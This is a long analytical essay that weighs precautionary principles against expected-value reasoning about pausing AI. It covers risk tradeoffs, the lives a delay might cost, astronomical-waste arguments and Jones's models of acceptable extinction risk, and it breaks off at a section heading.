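In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues that a strong burden of proof on either side leads to extreme conclusions, and he prefers to compare expected values. He adds that comparing them still justifies a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies. Every standard of proof implies a view about how bad it would be to allow a dangerous technology or block a safe one, so the break-even rule can be used to show how extreme a burden is.

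Requiring catastrophe to be more likely than not before society gives up AI makes sense only if the catastrophe would be no worse than losing AI's benefits. A standard of 95 percent, one way of putting "beyond reasonable doubt" into numbers, makes sense only if the catastrophe would be a nineteenth as bad as that loss. Hardly anyone believes either about human extinction. Requiring developers to prove that the risk is zero, however, makes sense only if no finite benefit could justify any risk.

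A burden of proof can settle who has to gather evidence about a technology's risks, but not how much risk society should accept. Developers have the models, the test results and the money, so it makes sense for them to produce evidence about safety, as drug companies do. It is also reasonable to expect people who want a restriction to show that it would reduce the risk enough to justify its drawbacks. They should need less evidence for a cheap testing requirement than for a halt that might delay cures for years.

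How long a decision lasts also matters when the evidence stays inconclusive. Under More's final rule, decision-makers set a trigger for revisiting their choice once conditions may have changed. Otherwise, a pause pending proof of safety could last forever, and officials who allow a technology until someone proves it dangerous might not withdraw permission before a catastrophe. With a review date, they would have to decide whether to renew the pause or permission based on the evidence available at the time.

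## Does precaution defeat itself when every option is risky?

A rule against taking risks helps only if there is a safe option. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that there usually isn't one, because restricting a technology also creates risks. He objects that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all", not that it makes society too timid.

### Sunstein's argument

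Sunstein reads the strong precautionary principle as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. The risk needs only a little scientific plausibility.

Regulation itself easily meets that standard. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Very large spending on safety can also harm health by making people poorer. The principle therefore requires a government both to restrict reactors, because they might be dangerous, and to leave them unrestricted, because burning more coal might be dangerous. It also forbids a compromise with fewer reactors and some extra coal, since that carries both risks.

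Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they assume that nature is benign. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, pay more attention to how bad an outcome is than to how likely, and forget that regulations have side effects. He thinks regulators should use a "wide viewscreen" and look at the risks on every side.

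Some of this psychology fits the AI debate well. Extinction would be a loss from the status quo, while an undiscovered cure is only a missed gain, so people may give the cure too little weight. But the same psychology can also make people complacent, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe and it doesn't come to mind as easily as a plane crash.

### Safety through wealth and experiment

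In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safe mainly by trying things, discovering what goes wrong and fixing it. A rule that allows no trial without a guarantee against error prevents them from learning. Wealth helps too, since a rich country has sturdier buildings and better hospitals when an earthquake strikes. Wildavsky therefore preferred building resilience to spending heavily on preventing dangers that experts can't predict well.

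For AI, this is a good reason to treat slower growth as a danger. It is a weaker reason to run a small risk of extinction, as Wood's distinction between harm and ruin implies.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener turned the general point into a method in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). The analyst identifies the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, and then the countervailing risks that the measure creates. Graham and Wiener sort the countervailing risks by whether they are the same kind as the target risk and whether they affect the same people.

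| Type of tradeoff | New risk | Possible example for an AI pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk offset | Same kind, same people | Development resumes too fast, and AI is more dangerous than before |
| Risk substitution | Different kind, same people | A pandemic strikes that AI could have helped to stop |
| Risk transfer | Same kind, different people | Hazardous experiments move to another country |
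| Risk transformation | Different kind, different people | Patients elsewhere lose a treatment that AI would have found |

The next step is to compare the sizes of the risks and look for a "risk-superior" option that lowers both. Sunstein's paralysis then disappears, because a comparison can favor one side. An optimist who names a countervailing risk therefore still has to compare it with the risk that precaution would reduce. The possibility that a pause might cause a war doesn't settle whether to pause, just as the possibility that a seat belt might trap someone in a burning car doesn't settle whether to wear one.

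### Which kinds of precaution does the objection defeat?

Sunstein criticizes only strong precaution, and he finds the European Commission's guidelines mostly sensible. Under these guidelines, officials should examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, so a regulator can still take the coal into account.

Even a strong principle can avoid most of his examples if it applies only to threats of extinction. Dirtier air and delayed medicines would not trigger it. Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence could rely on this narrower rule, and to paralyze it an optimist would have to show that the prohibition might itself lead to an existential catastrophe. (Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would then be no help either, since extinction would be possible both ways.)

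The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different difficulty in a comment on an article about how humanity might survive AI. A precautionary principle needs a threshold of risk, and whether AI crosses it depends on how many decisions one considers together. Many new models that each add very little danger may together add a lot. Suppose that 100 successive models each carry a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that assessed them separately against a 1 percent threshold would approve each one, yet the combined risk is about 4.9 percent. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the decisions together, given how they have handled climate change.

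Vredenburgh's problem makes the principle too permissive in practice, whereas Sunstein's makes it forbid everything. Comparing expected values avoids both problems if the analyst divides the benefits, as well as the risks, among the models. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as the combined benefits of 100 models are good, the break-even probability is about 1 percent for the whole series but only 0.01 percent for a single model. Both the series and each model in it fail the test.

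### Could faster progress protect people from other catastrophes?

An AI that stays under human control might help people detect new diseases, counter biological weapons and avoid wars. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1 in 10. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists his figures for the other main risks: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Each is much smaller than the figure for AI, but together they come to about 8 percent. If superintelligence arrived early and removed these risks, humanity would face one great danger instead of several in a row. But researchers would have less time to learn how to control it, according to the same paper.

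The most developed argument for speed comes from the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They suppose that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet good at preventing it. In their simplest model, each level of technology has a hazard rate, the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe. The probability of surviving indefinitely is

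*e*^(−*X*),

where *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future years. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for *X* to be finite, faster progress raises the chance of survival, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. Suppose that a stage of development carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Getting through it in 50 years means a risk of about 4.9 percent, and getting through it in 25 means about 2.5 percent. Stopping there forever would be fatal, since even a small yearly risk approaches certainty if it never ends.

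Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might fall. In a fuller version of the model, new technology adds danger unless society gives up some consumption to offset it, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky production process. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises at first and then declines, as pollution has in some industrial countries.

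In the authors' simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The result depends on several conditions:

- Progress speeds up across the board. Accelerating dangerous technologies without the protective ones can lower the chance of survival.
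- The danger comes from living with a technology (state risk) rather than from introducing it (transition risk).
- A richer society can reduce the hazard without cutting its consumption below the old level, and its risk aversion (gamma) is above 1. At 1 or below, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is inevitable.
- Governments respond at least roughly as well as they should.

AI casts doubt on nearly all of these. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article that calls speeding up AI "the solution to AI risk", uses the growth model to explain why faster may be safer. But speeding up AI is not the same as speeding up everything, at least until AI itself accelerates protective research. The main fear about superintelligence is also largely a transition risk. If the danger comes once, when superintelligence is built, then building it sooner doesn't by itself change the odds of catastrophe,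 and building it before anyone has checked that it is safe makes them worse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. In the abstract of a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. They add, in a passage from that version quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. 2PM still concludes that people should outrun risk rather than slow down. The model does imply that permanent stagnation is dangerous, but we can infer little from that about a pause of a few years in one field.

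In the simulation, freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would add ten years of risk at 0.1 percent a year, or only about 1 percent in total. If AI posed a separate, one-time danger, the freeze would offset its added risk by reducing that danger by about one percentage point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They single out Andreessen's manifesto as a reaction to AI regulation that their results may not support.

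The assumption about good policy has also drawn criticism. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early version argued that countries may spend on dangerous technology however rich they become, because they fear conquest. This objection matters more for AI than for pollution, because a government rarely gains a military advantage by polluting.

In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, nobody mitigates the risk from transformative AI, and faster growth raises the extinction hazard. With risk aversion above 1, their planner then tolerates very little existential risk, no matter how much AI accelerates growth. The same preferences that make people want to avoid AI in this scenario make growth safe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because people there can use their wealth to reduce the risk.

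*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) roughly estimates the odds on a similar question about biology. It gives a 25 percent chance that the experts most worried about new biological dangers are right, a 50 percent chance that the pace of science can still affect when the danger begins, and a 50 percent chance that faster science can't help people reach safety sooner. Multiplying these gives a 6.25 percent chance that faster science is harmful in this way. That is low enough to support science in general, but the odds for AI could be quite different.

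### Could a pause make AI itself more dangerous?

Even if AI did nothing to reduce other dangers, a pause could make AI riskier. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He calls them "many and quite plausible", but he presents them as possibilities and gives no evidence for most. Four of them are most relevant here.

One risk of a pause is an overhang. If developers stop training larger models but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. If chips and algorithms each became twice as efficient every two years, for example, the same budget would buy 64 times as much effective computing after six years. The long record of improvement in both makes an overhang a serious concern, but that record is only indirect evidence,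 since nobody has yet halted frontier AI worldwide and then resumed. A pause would probably reduce demand for AI chips and slow research on algorithms, and governments could lift it in steps.

The work might also move to less careful developers or to militaries, and there is better evidence for this. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its weapons program, and in 1979 an anthrax leak from a military facility killed more than 60 people. The treaty may still have prevented other programs, so the example shows that bans can be evaded but not that they make things worse overall. How much AI work would move to rival countries is a separate question.

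Bostrom also worries that ignored warnings will discredit the people who gave them. In March 2023, signatories of an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. The developers carried on, and no catastrophe followed. But official interest in AI safety grew, and the British government hosted an international summit on it that November. This looks more like the benefit Bostrom concedes, that calls for a pause may stimulate safety work, though one case can't show what would happen after several false alarms.

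Finally, enforcing a pause could require controls that push society toward totalitarianism. Emergency powers tend to last. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date and later made most of them permanent. But international inspectors have monitored civilian nuclear facilities for decades without turning the countries they visit into police states. AI could be harder to police if dangerous models eventually run on ordinary computers, so the risk of totalitarianism probably grows the longer a pause lasts.

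These dangers can't simply be added together, because some rule out others. An ignored call for a pause can't also produce a worldwide enforcement regime. The risks also depend on how the pause is designed. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its head start for extra safety work, because that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban with effective inspections might limit secret military work, but it would be more likely to become permanent.

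*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also suggests that limiting competing firms' resources could help or hurt, depending on the state of the race. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other.

### A five-year pause in numbers

To see how these effects might compare, suppose that AI carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe if development continues, and that a five-year pause gives safety researchers time to reduce it. Bostrom uses a simple formula in which the risk after *t* years is

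*p*₀(1 − *g*)^*t*,

where *p*₀ is the initial risk and *g* is the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. If *g* is 5 percent, the risk falls to about 7.7 percent.

Ord's figures for the other dangers, spread evenly over the century, give a risk of roughly 0.09 percent a year, or 0.4 percent over five years. Counting all of this risk against the pause is generous to the optimist, because it assumes that a successful AI would end those dangers at once.

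| | Safety work removes 5% of AI risk a year | Safety work removes 1% a year | AI risk starts at 0.12%, and 5% of it goes each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI risk without a pause | 10% | 10% | 0.12% |
| AI risk after a successful pause | 7.7% | 9.5% | 0.09% |
| Other existential risk during the pause | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.44% |
| Total risk with the pause | 8.1% | 9.9% | 0.53% |

Then suppose that a pause can backfire, through an overhang or careless secret work, and leave a 15 percent risk from AI instead. If safety progress is 5 percent a year, the pause still lowers the total risk unless the chance of backfiring exceeds about 26 percent. If progress is 1 percent a year, a 2 percent chance of backfiring is enough to make the pause harmful. An optimist who considers the direct risk high can therefore oppose this pause only by arguing that the extra time would achieve little or that the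 pause would probably go wrong.

The last column uses the typical skeptic's estimate from the 2023 forecasting debate. With that estimate, the pause more than quadruples the total risk even if nothing backfires. But this result combines a skeptic's figure for AI with figures for everything else from Ord, who is much more worried. If the other risks were smaller in the same proportion, they would add only about 0.005 percentage points over five years, while the pause would remove about 0.03. The pause would then reduce existential risk very slightly, and the argument against it would have to rely on its other harms, such as deaths from diseases that AI could have cured.

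## How many lives would delaying AI cost?

The worst harm that optimists attribute to delaying AI is deaths from diseases it could have cured. Andreessen makes this point most bluntly in his manifesto for a16z, where he writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone seriously wants to slow down AI in science and medicine, and pointed out that AI could end lives too.

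In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) writes that delaying AI by a decade would mean that nearly a billion people die of disease and aging who might otherwise have lived on. Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work with AI, would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He favors acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

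Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper consider the same deaths in *The costs of caution*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but recommend slowing AI down because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seems too high. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. The essay mentions grandparents in their nineties, whose best chance of living more than a few more years may be faster AI. One reader, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, also favored slowing down.

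### Deaths per year of delay

About 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people died in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu's regularly updated page *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023). That is 0.77 percent. StatisticsTimes (2025) puts daily deaths at 172,975, somewhat more than the essay's 150,000.

Let *f* be the share of these deaths that AI would avert once its medical benefits had fully arrived. A one-year delay then costs *f* × 63 million lives. If the delay also lowers the probability of extinction by *r*, it saves an expected *r* × 8.2 billion lives. It saves more living people than it costs when

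*r* > 0.0077*f*,

or 0.77*f* percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would avert (*f*) | Lives lost per year of delay | Risk reduction needed, counting lives | Risk reduction needed, counting years of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 million | 0.77 points | 0.44 points |
| 0.1 | 6.3 million | 0.077 points | 0.044 points |
| 0.01 | 630,000 | 0.0077 points | 0.0044 points |

The top row would require an end to aging, accidents and war. Even the middle row, a tenth of all deaths, is ambitious. Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* that 4.67 million children under five died in 2023, so AI could prevent all of those deaths and still not reach a tenth. The bottom row is roughly the number of people who die of malaria each year.

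The last column is lower because most people who die are old. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, another paper from the same research project, estimates that people lost 1.81 billion years of life in 2023. That is about 30 years for each of the 60.1 million deaths that Schumacher and colleagues count for that year. Assuming the average living person has 50 years left, people would lose 410 billion years of life in an extinction.

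Thirty years per death is a generous figure, because it assumes that everyone who died would otherwise have reached a standard life expectancy, and many would not have. A frail person cured of cancer may soon die of something else. If averting a death added only ten years of life, the threshold would fall to about 0.15*f* percentage points. Counting illness raises the threshold, since people also lost the equivalent of 990 million healthy years to conditions such as back pain, depression and anxiety. If AI relieved illness as effectively as it averted deaths, the threshold would be about 0.7*f*. If AI stopped aging altogether, an old person who died just before the cure would lose about as much as a young one, and the threshold would go back to around 0.77*f*.

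Whether a delay would save lives overall depends heavily on the estimated risk. The typical skeptic in the 2023 forecasting debate put the risk at 0.12 percent. At that level, a one-year delay that removed the whole risk would still lead to more deaths than it prevented if *f* were above 0.16, even if all of that risk were extinction risk. If the risk were 2 percent, a one-year delay that removed a twentieth of it would be worthwhile only if *f* were below 0.13. If the risk were 20 percent, removing a twentieth of it would justify the delay even if AI could prevent every death.

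Barnett's figure is too high for a delay that starts now. At the 2025 rate, 630 million people die in a decade from all causes, including accidents and violence that medicine might not prevent. The total for a decade would approach a billion only if about 100 million people died each year. StatisticsTimes reports a United Nations projection of 122.9 million deaths in 2100, so the figure could fit a delay late this century.

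The correction doesn't affect the delay Barnett accepts, which is one year to cut the risk by ten percentage points. That cut saves an expected 820 million lives, at least 13 times as many as a year's delay could lose. The correction does matter for the delay he rejects, which is a decade to cut the risk by one point. That cut saves an expected 82 million lives, so the delay loses more lives than it saves only if AI would avert more than 13% of deaths (*f* > 0.13). If AI would avert a tenth of deaths, the decade's delay would lose 63 million lives and save 82 million.

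Barnett also expects *r* to be small. Like Wildavsky and Thierer, he thinks technologies become safer through trial and error, which a halt would interrupt. But during a pause in training more capable systems, developers could keep learning from the ones already in use. They couldn't learn about problems that appear only in stronger systems, which is a better argument for Barnett's side.

### How many deaths could AI avert?

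The case for a high *f* rests on how much research AI could do. *The costs of caution* imagines replacing tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of AI researchers, each better than any human. According to the essay, someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

Several readers answered that a shortage of researchers isn't the main thing holding medicine back. One pointed out that scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, but the vaccines then had to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution. Similarly, Charlie Guthmann commented on Barnett's post that GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic, have been in development for about half a century. Guthmann thinks drug approval would take at least seven years even if AI invented the drug instantly. On that estimate,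 AI good enough to invent drugs in 2030 wouldn't significantly change the drugs people take until the early 2040s.

The few drugs that AI has helped to design can't show how large *f* is. In 2025, the company Insilico Medicine published the results of a trial of one such drug, for a deadly form of lung scarring. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some, but the trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. The result is encouraging for that drug but is almost no help in judging whether *f* is closer to 0.01 or to 1.

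Slow trials reduce the number of deaths caused by delaying AI less than they seem to. Suppose AI designs a cure in 2030 and patients receive it in 2040. If society delays the AI by a year, patients receive the cure in 2041, and those it would have saved during that extra year die. If testing took only two years, the same delay would move the cure from 2032 to 2033, and about as many people would die.

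The time needed for testing changes who would be harmed by a pause. *The costs of caution* responds to a tweet by Josh Cason, who objected to a moratorium on behalf of terminally ill people who might not live until Christmas. With ten years of testing ahead, nearly all of those patients would die whether or not society paused. A pause now would mostly harm people who are healthy today, so it is wrong to attribute each day's 173,000 deaths to that day's delay.

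Bottlenecks reduce deaths from delaying AI only when they, rather than a lack of AI, are holding up the cure. If companies already have more promising drugs than they can test, another year of research by AI just makes the queue longer. A long lag also gives other researchers time to find the same cure without advanced AI. But AI might remove some bottlenecks itself. One reply to the vaccine example is that AI could find reliable ways to test drugs without human trials, or plan production so that factories waste nothing. If such a system arrived in 2035 and brought a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040, five years of trials would hardly matter.

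Discoveries also have to reach people. Another reader of the essay noted that the poor still die of diseases that medicine can already cure, and asked why the owners of advanced AI would treat them any better. Guthmann added that people keep smoking and drinking even though they know the dangers. AI might help indirectly by making countries rich enough to pay for better care, but *f* can be near 1 only if nearly everyone gets the treatment and takes it.

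### How much of the benefit needs the riskiest systems?

A pause limited to the most capable general-purpose AI would still let doctors use existing systems and let scientists build specialized ones. For such a pause, *f* should include only the deaths that the paused AI would prevent and nothing else would. If AI could eventually prevent 40 percent of deaths and specialized tools could prevent half of those, *f* would be 0.2, and the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.31 to 0.15 percentage points.

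Guy Raveh, another commenter on Barnett's post, thinks this separation is realistic. Raveh argues that most of AI's contributions to science so far have come from tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while the systems that worry people are mainly large language models. Society could speed up work on the scientific tools while slowing down work on language models.

Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He says more medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He therefore doubts that better medical AI alone would cure cancer or reverse aging. He thinks the abilities that make general agents useful also make them risky, so removing the danger would mean losing some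 of the benefit.

If Barnett is right, delaying general AI would lead to many deaths, but the same reasoning makes it harder to be confident that the risk is low. He argues elsewhere in the post that AI able to cause extinction would have to be powerful enough to help people just as much. That may be true of what it could eventually do, but the harm could come sooner, because a new medicine needs trials, factories and clinics, while a contagious pathogen spreads without them.

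Specialized systems can be dangerous too. A commenter on *The costs of caution* warned that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilization. A pause designed to protect medical progress would therefore have to restrict some medical AI.

### Astronomical waste

All these sums count only people alive now. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who could exist in the future, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a delay. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers a future in which humanity settles other star systems. Barnett cites an estimate that such a future would support far more than 10^23 lives.

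A year's delay means that stars burn for another year without supporting anyone, but extinction wastes everything they could ever have supported. If the usable period lasts *T* years, a delay of *d* years is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

*d*/*T*.

If *T* is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay needs to reduce the risk by only one in a billion, compared with about one in 130 if only living people count and AI would prevent every death. The value of *f* then barely matters, since 63 million lives are negligible compared with 10^23.

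Barnett rejects this argument partly because nobody can predict the effects of a policy over such periods. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and few people would support a devastating war because someone calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should likewise depend mainly on effects that people can foresee.

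That is a reasonable standard, but medical benefits must meet it too. Guthmann objects that Barnett can't claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. Some long-run outcomes may also be easier to predict than others. Guthmann suggests that an observer five million years ago could not have foreseen cities but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees.

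### Could AI successors preserve what matters?

Barnett's main reply is that AI differs from an asteroid, which could leave a lifeless planet. AI systems that killed humanity would presumably still exist, and they might build a civilization of their own and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "replacement catastrophe". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but AIs might still live the 10^23 later lives. In that case, the comparison again involves only present lives, and the threshold returns to 0.77*f*.

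David Denkenberger answered in the comments that this argument works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. With numbers this large, a difference of one part in a billion would still outweigh the lives of everyone alive today. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone it, in which case humans would keep control only briefly by astronomical standards and the long-run future would be the same.

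Denkenberger pointed out that Barnett's argument works only if humans are certain to lose control eventually. If there is a 1 percent chance that preventing a takeover secures human control for good, and a future run by AI would be 10 percent worse than one run by humans, then preventing the takeover is worth a thousandth of 10^23 lives. That is 10^20 lives, or about 12 billion times the present population.

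This calculation depends on the AI future being worse. If it is equally likely to be better by the same amount, the expected difference is zero and the astronomical argument for delay fails. Denkenberger says the vast majority of people expect it to be worse. Barnett's doubts about long-range forecasts would justify not trusting that majority, but they also make it hard to be confident that AI successors would create anything valuable.

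One reason they might not is that AIs may not be conscious. A galaxy full of AIs that feel nothing could be, in a phrase of Bostrom's that Barnett quotes, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce moral value. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, accepts that AIs may well be conscious but thinks their minds could be far stranger than Barnett supposes. They might have experiences only in short episodes that end with each task, which would make a lasting civilization less likely.

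Some routes to human extinction would leave no AI successors. Toby Tremlett gave the example of people using AI to develop a biological weapon before AI systems could maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power plants would eventually fail and the AIs would stop too. Barnett's distinction between AI and an asteroid would not apply to that catastrophe, so Bostrom's original argument would.

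## How much extinction risk could the benefits justify?

Some people would accept a risk of extinction even for benefits that save no lives. Aaronson's February 2023 post *Should GPT exist?* introduced the Faust parameter, the highest risk of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson's own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent. Aaronson hoped the answers would include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of consciousness.

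Aaronson's Faust parameter measures only how much the answers are worth to someone, but some readers took it for an estimate of the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it was so low, which led Aaronson to give his separate estimate of a 2 percent chance that AI plays a central role in extinction. Under the break-even rule, a Faust parameter of 2 percent means a catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as learning the answers would be good. If the risk is also 2 percent, the answers alone only just justify it. One reader objected that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30 percent. Someone who agreed could keep Aaronson's Faust parameter and still oppose AI.

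### When should society switch AI off?

The most detailed attempt to calculate an acceptable risk is *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024). Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximize everyone's expected well-being and must decide how long to use a powerful AI.

Using the AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but each year of use carries a probability *δ* (delta) of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−*δT*). To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors consume the same amount forever afterward. If *u*(*c*) is the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption *c*, and death counts as zero, the planner chooses *T* to maximize

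*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*)).

The size of the population and the discount rate only multiply this expression, so they don't affect the best *T*.

Running the AI slightly longer brings an expected loss of *δ* × *u*(*c*), because everyone might die. It also brings a gain of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should continue until the loss equals the gain, which means until

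*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

Dividing *u*(*c*) by *u*′(*c*) gives the value of a year of life in dollars, and dividing that by *c* gives it in years of consumption. The planner should use AI until this last value equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

Jones starts with a 40-year-old American who has 40 years left and whose life is worth $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them but they still want to live. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, or gamma.

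Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, which is five times the American average over the past 150 years and deliberately generous to AI. For the annual risk, Jones uses either 1 or 2 percent, both made up for illustration.

| Annual risk | Gamma | Consumption multiplies by | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
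| 1% | 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, gamma is 1, which economists call log utility, so the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of *c*/*c*₀. With 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the planner stops when that value reaches 10. The logarithm must therefore rise by 4, which means consumption must multiply by *e*⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about one in three. By comparison, American output per person has only doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*.

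This number, the most striking in the paper, is very sensitive to the annual risk, so it supports going ahead less strongly than it seems to. At 2 percent, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below the threshold of 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on. At 1.5 percent, the planner would use it for just under seven years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. If a planner ran the AI for 40 years believing the annual risk was 1 percent when it was really 2 percent, the chance of killing everyone would be 55 percent. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two.

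The planner stops much sooner with a higher gamma, even at 1 percent. If gamma is 2, the value of a year of life rises almost in proportion to consumption and reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer. If gamma is 3, it rises roughly with the square of consumption.

Well-being has a ceiling whenever gamma is above 1. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6. When gamma is 2, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. When gamma is 3, the ceiling is 6.5, and it makes little sense to run a large risk of losing the 6 for the chance of gaining at most 0.5.

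### One gamble, taken once

Jones's second model is closer to the usual debate about superintelligence. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. Let *U*₀ be total discounted well-being without AI and *U*_AI the total with it, if everyone survives. Adopting AI is worthwhile when (1 − *δ*)*U*_AI is greater than *U*₀, so the risk cutoff is

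*δ** = 1 − *U*₀/*U*_AI.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. After subtracting the birth rate, the discount rate is 1 percent. When gamma is 2, total well-being for each person alive at the start is

7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*),

where *m* is the death rate. The first term is what people would have if they were already at the ceiling, and the second is how far they fall short because they aren't infinitely rich. Without AI, this comes to 350 − 25 = 325. With 10 percent growth, it is about 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

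| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the October 2025 slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) puts the cutoff at "2% or less" for a gamma of 2 or 3, without any medical gains. This is lower than the working paper's 4.9 percent for a gamma of 2, but leads to much the same advice.

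The columns for infinite wealth describe a singularity, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With a gamma of 2, a singularity raises the cutoff only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. Ordinary growth also limits the cutoff, because at 2 percent a year people would eventually get close to the ceiling without AI. If consumption never grew without AI, the cutoff for a singularity would be about 14 percent.

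If gamma is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, which is a reason to prefer a gamma above 1. Values between 1 and 2 still leave much room for disagreement, since the same formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent when gamma is 1.5. Jones suggests in the slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, so the people building AI could be attracted to a gamble that most others would refuse. The poor also have more to gain from extra consumption than the rich, which raises the question of who may accept the risk for everyone else.

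### Why longer lives change the answer

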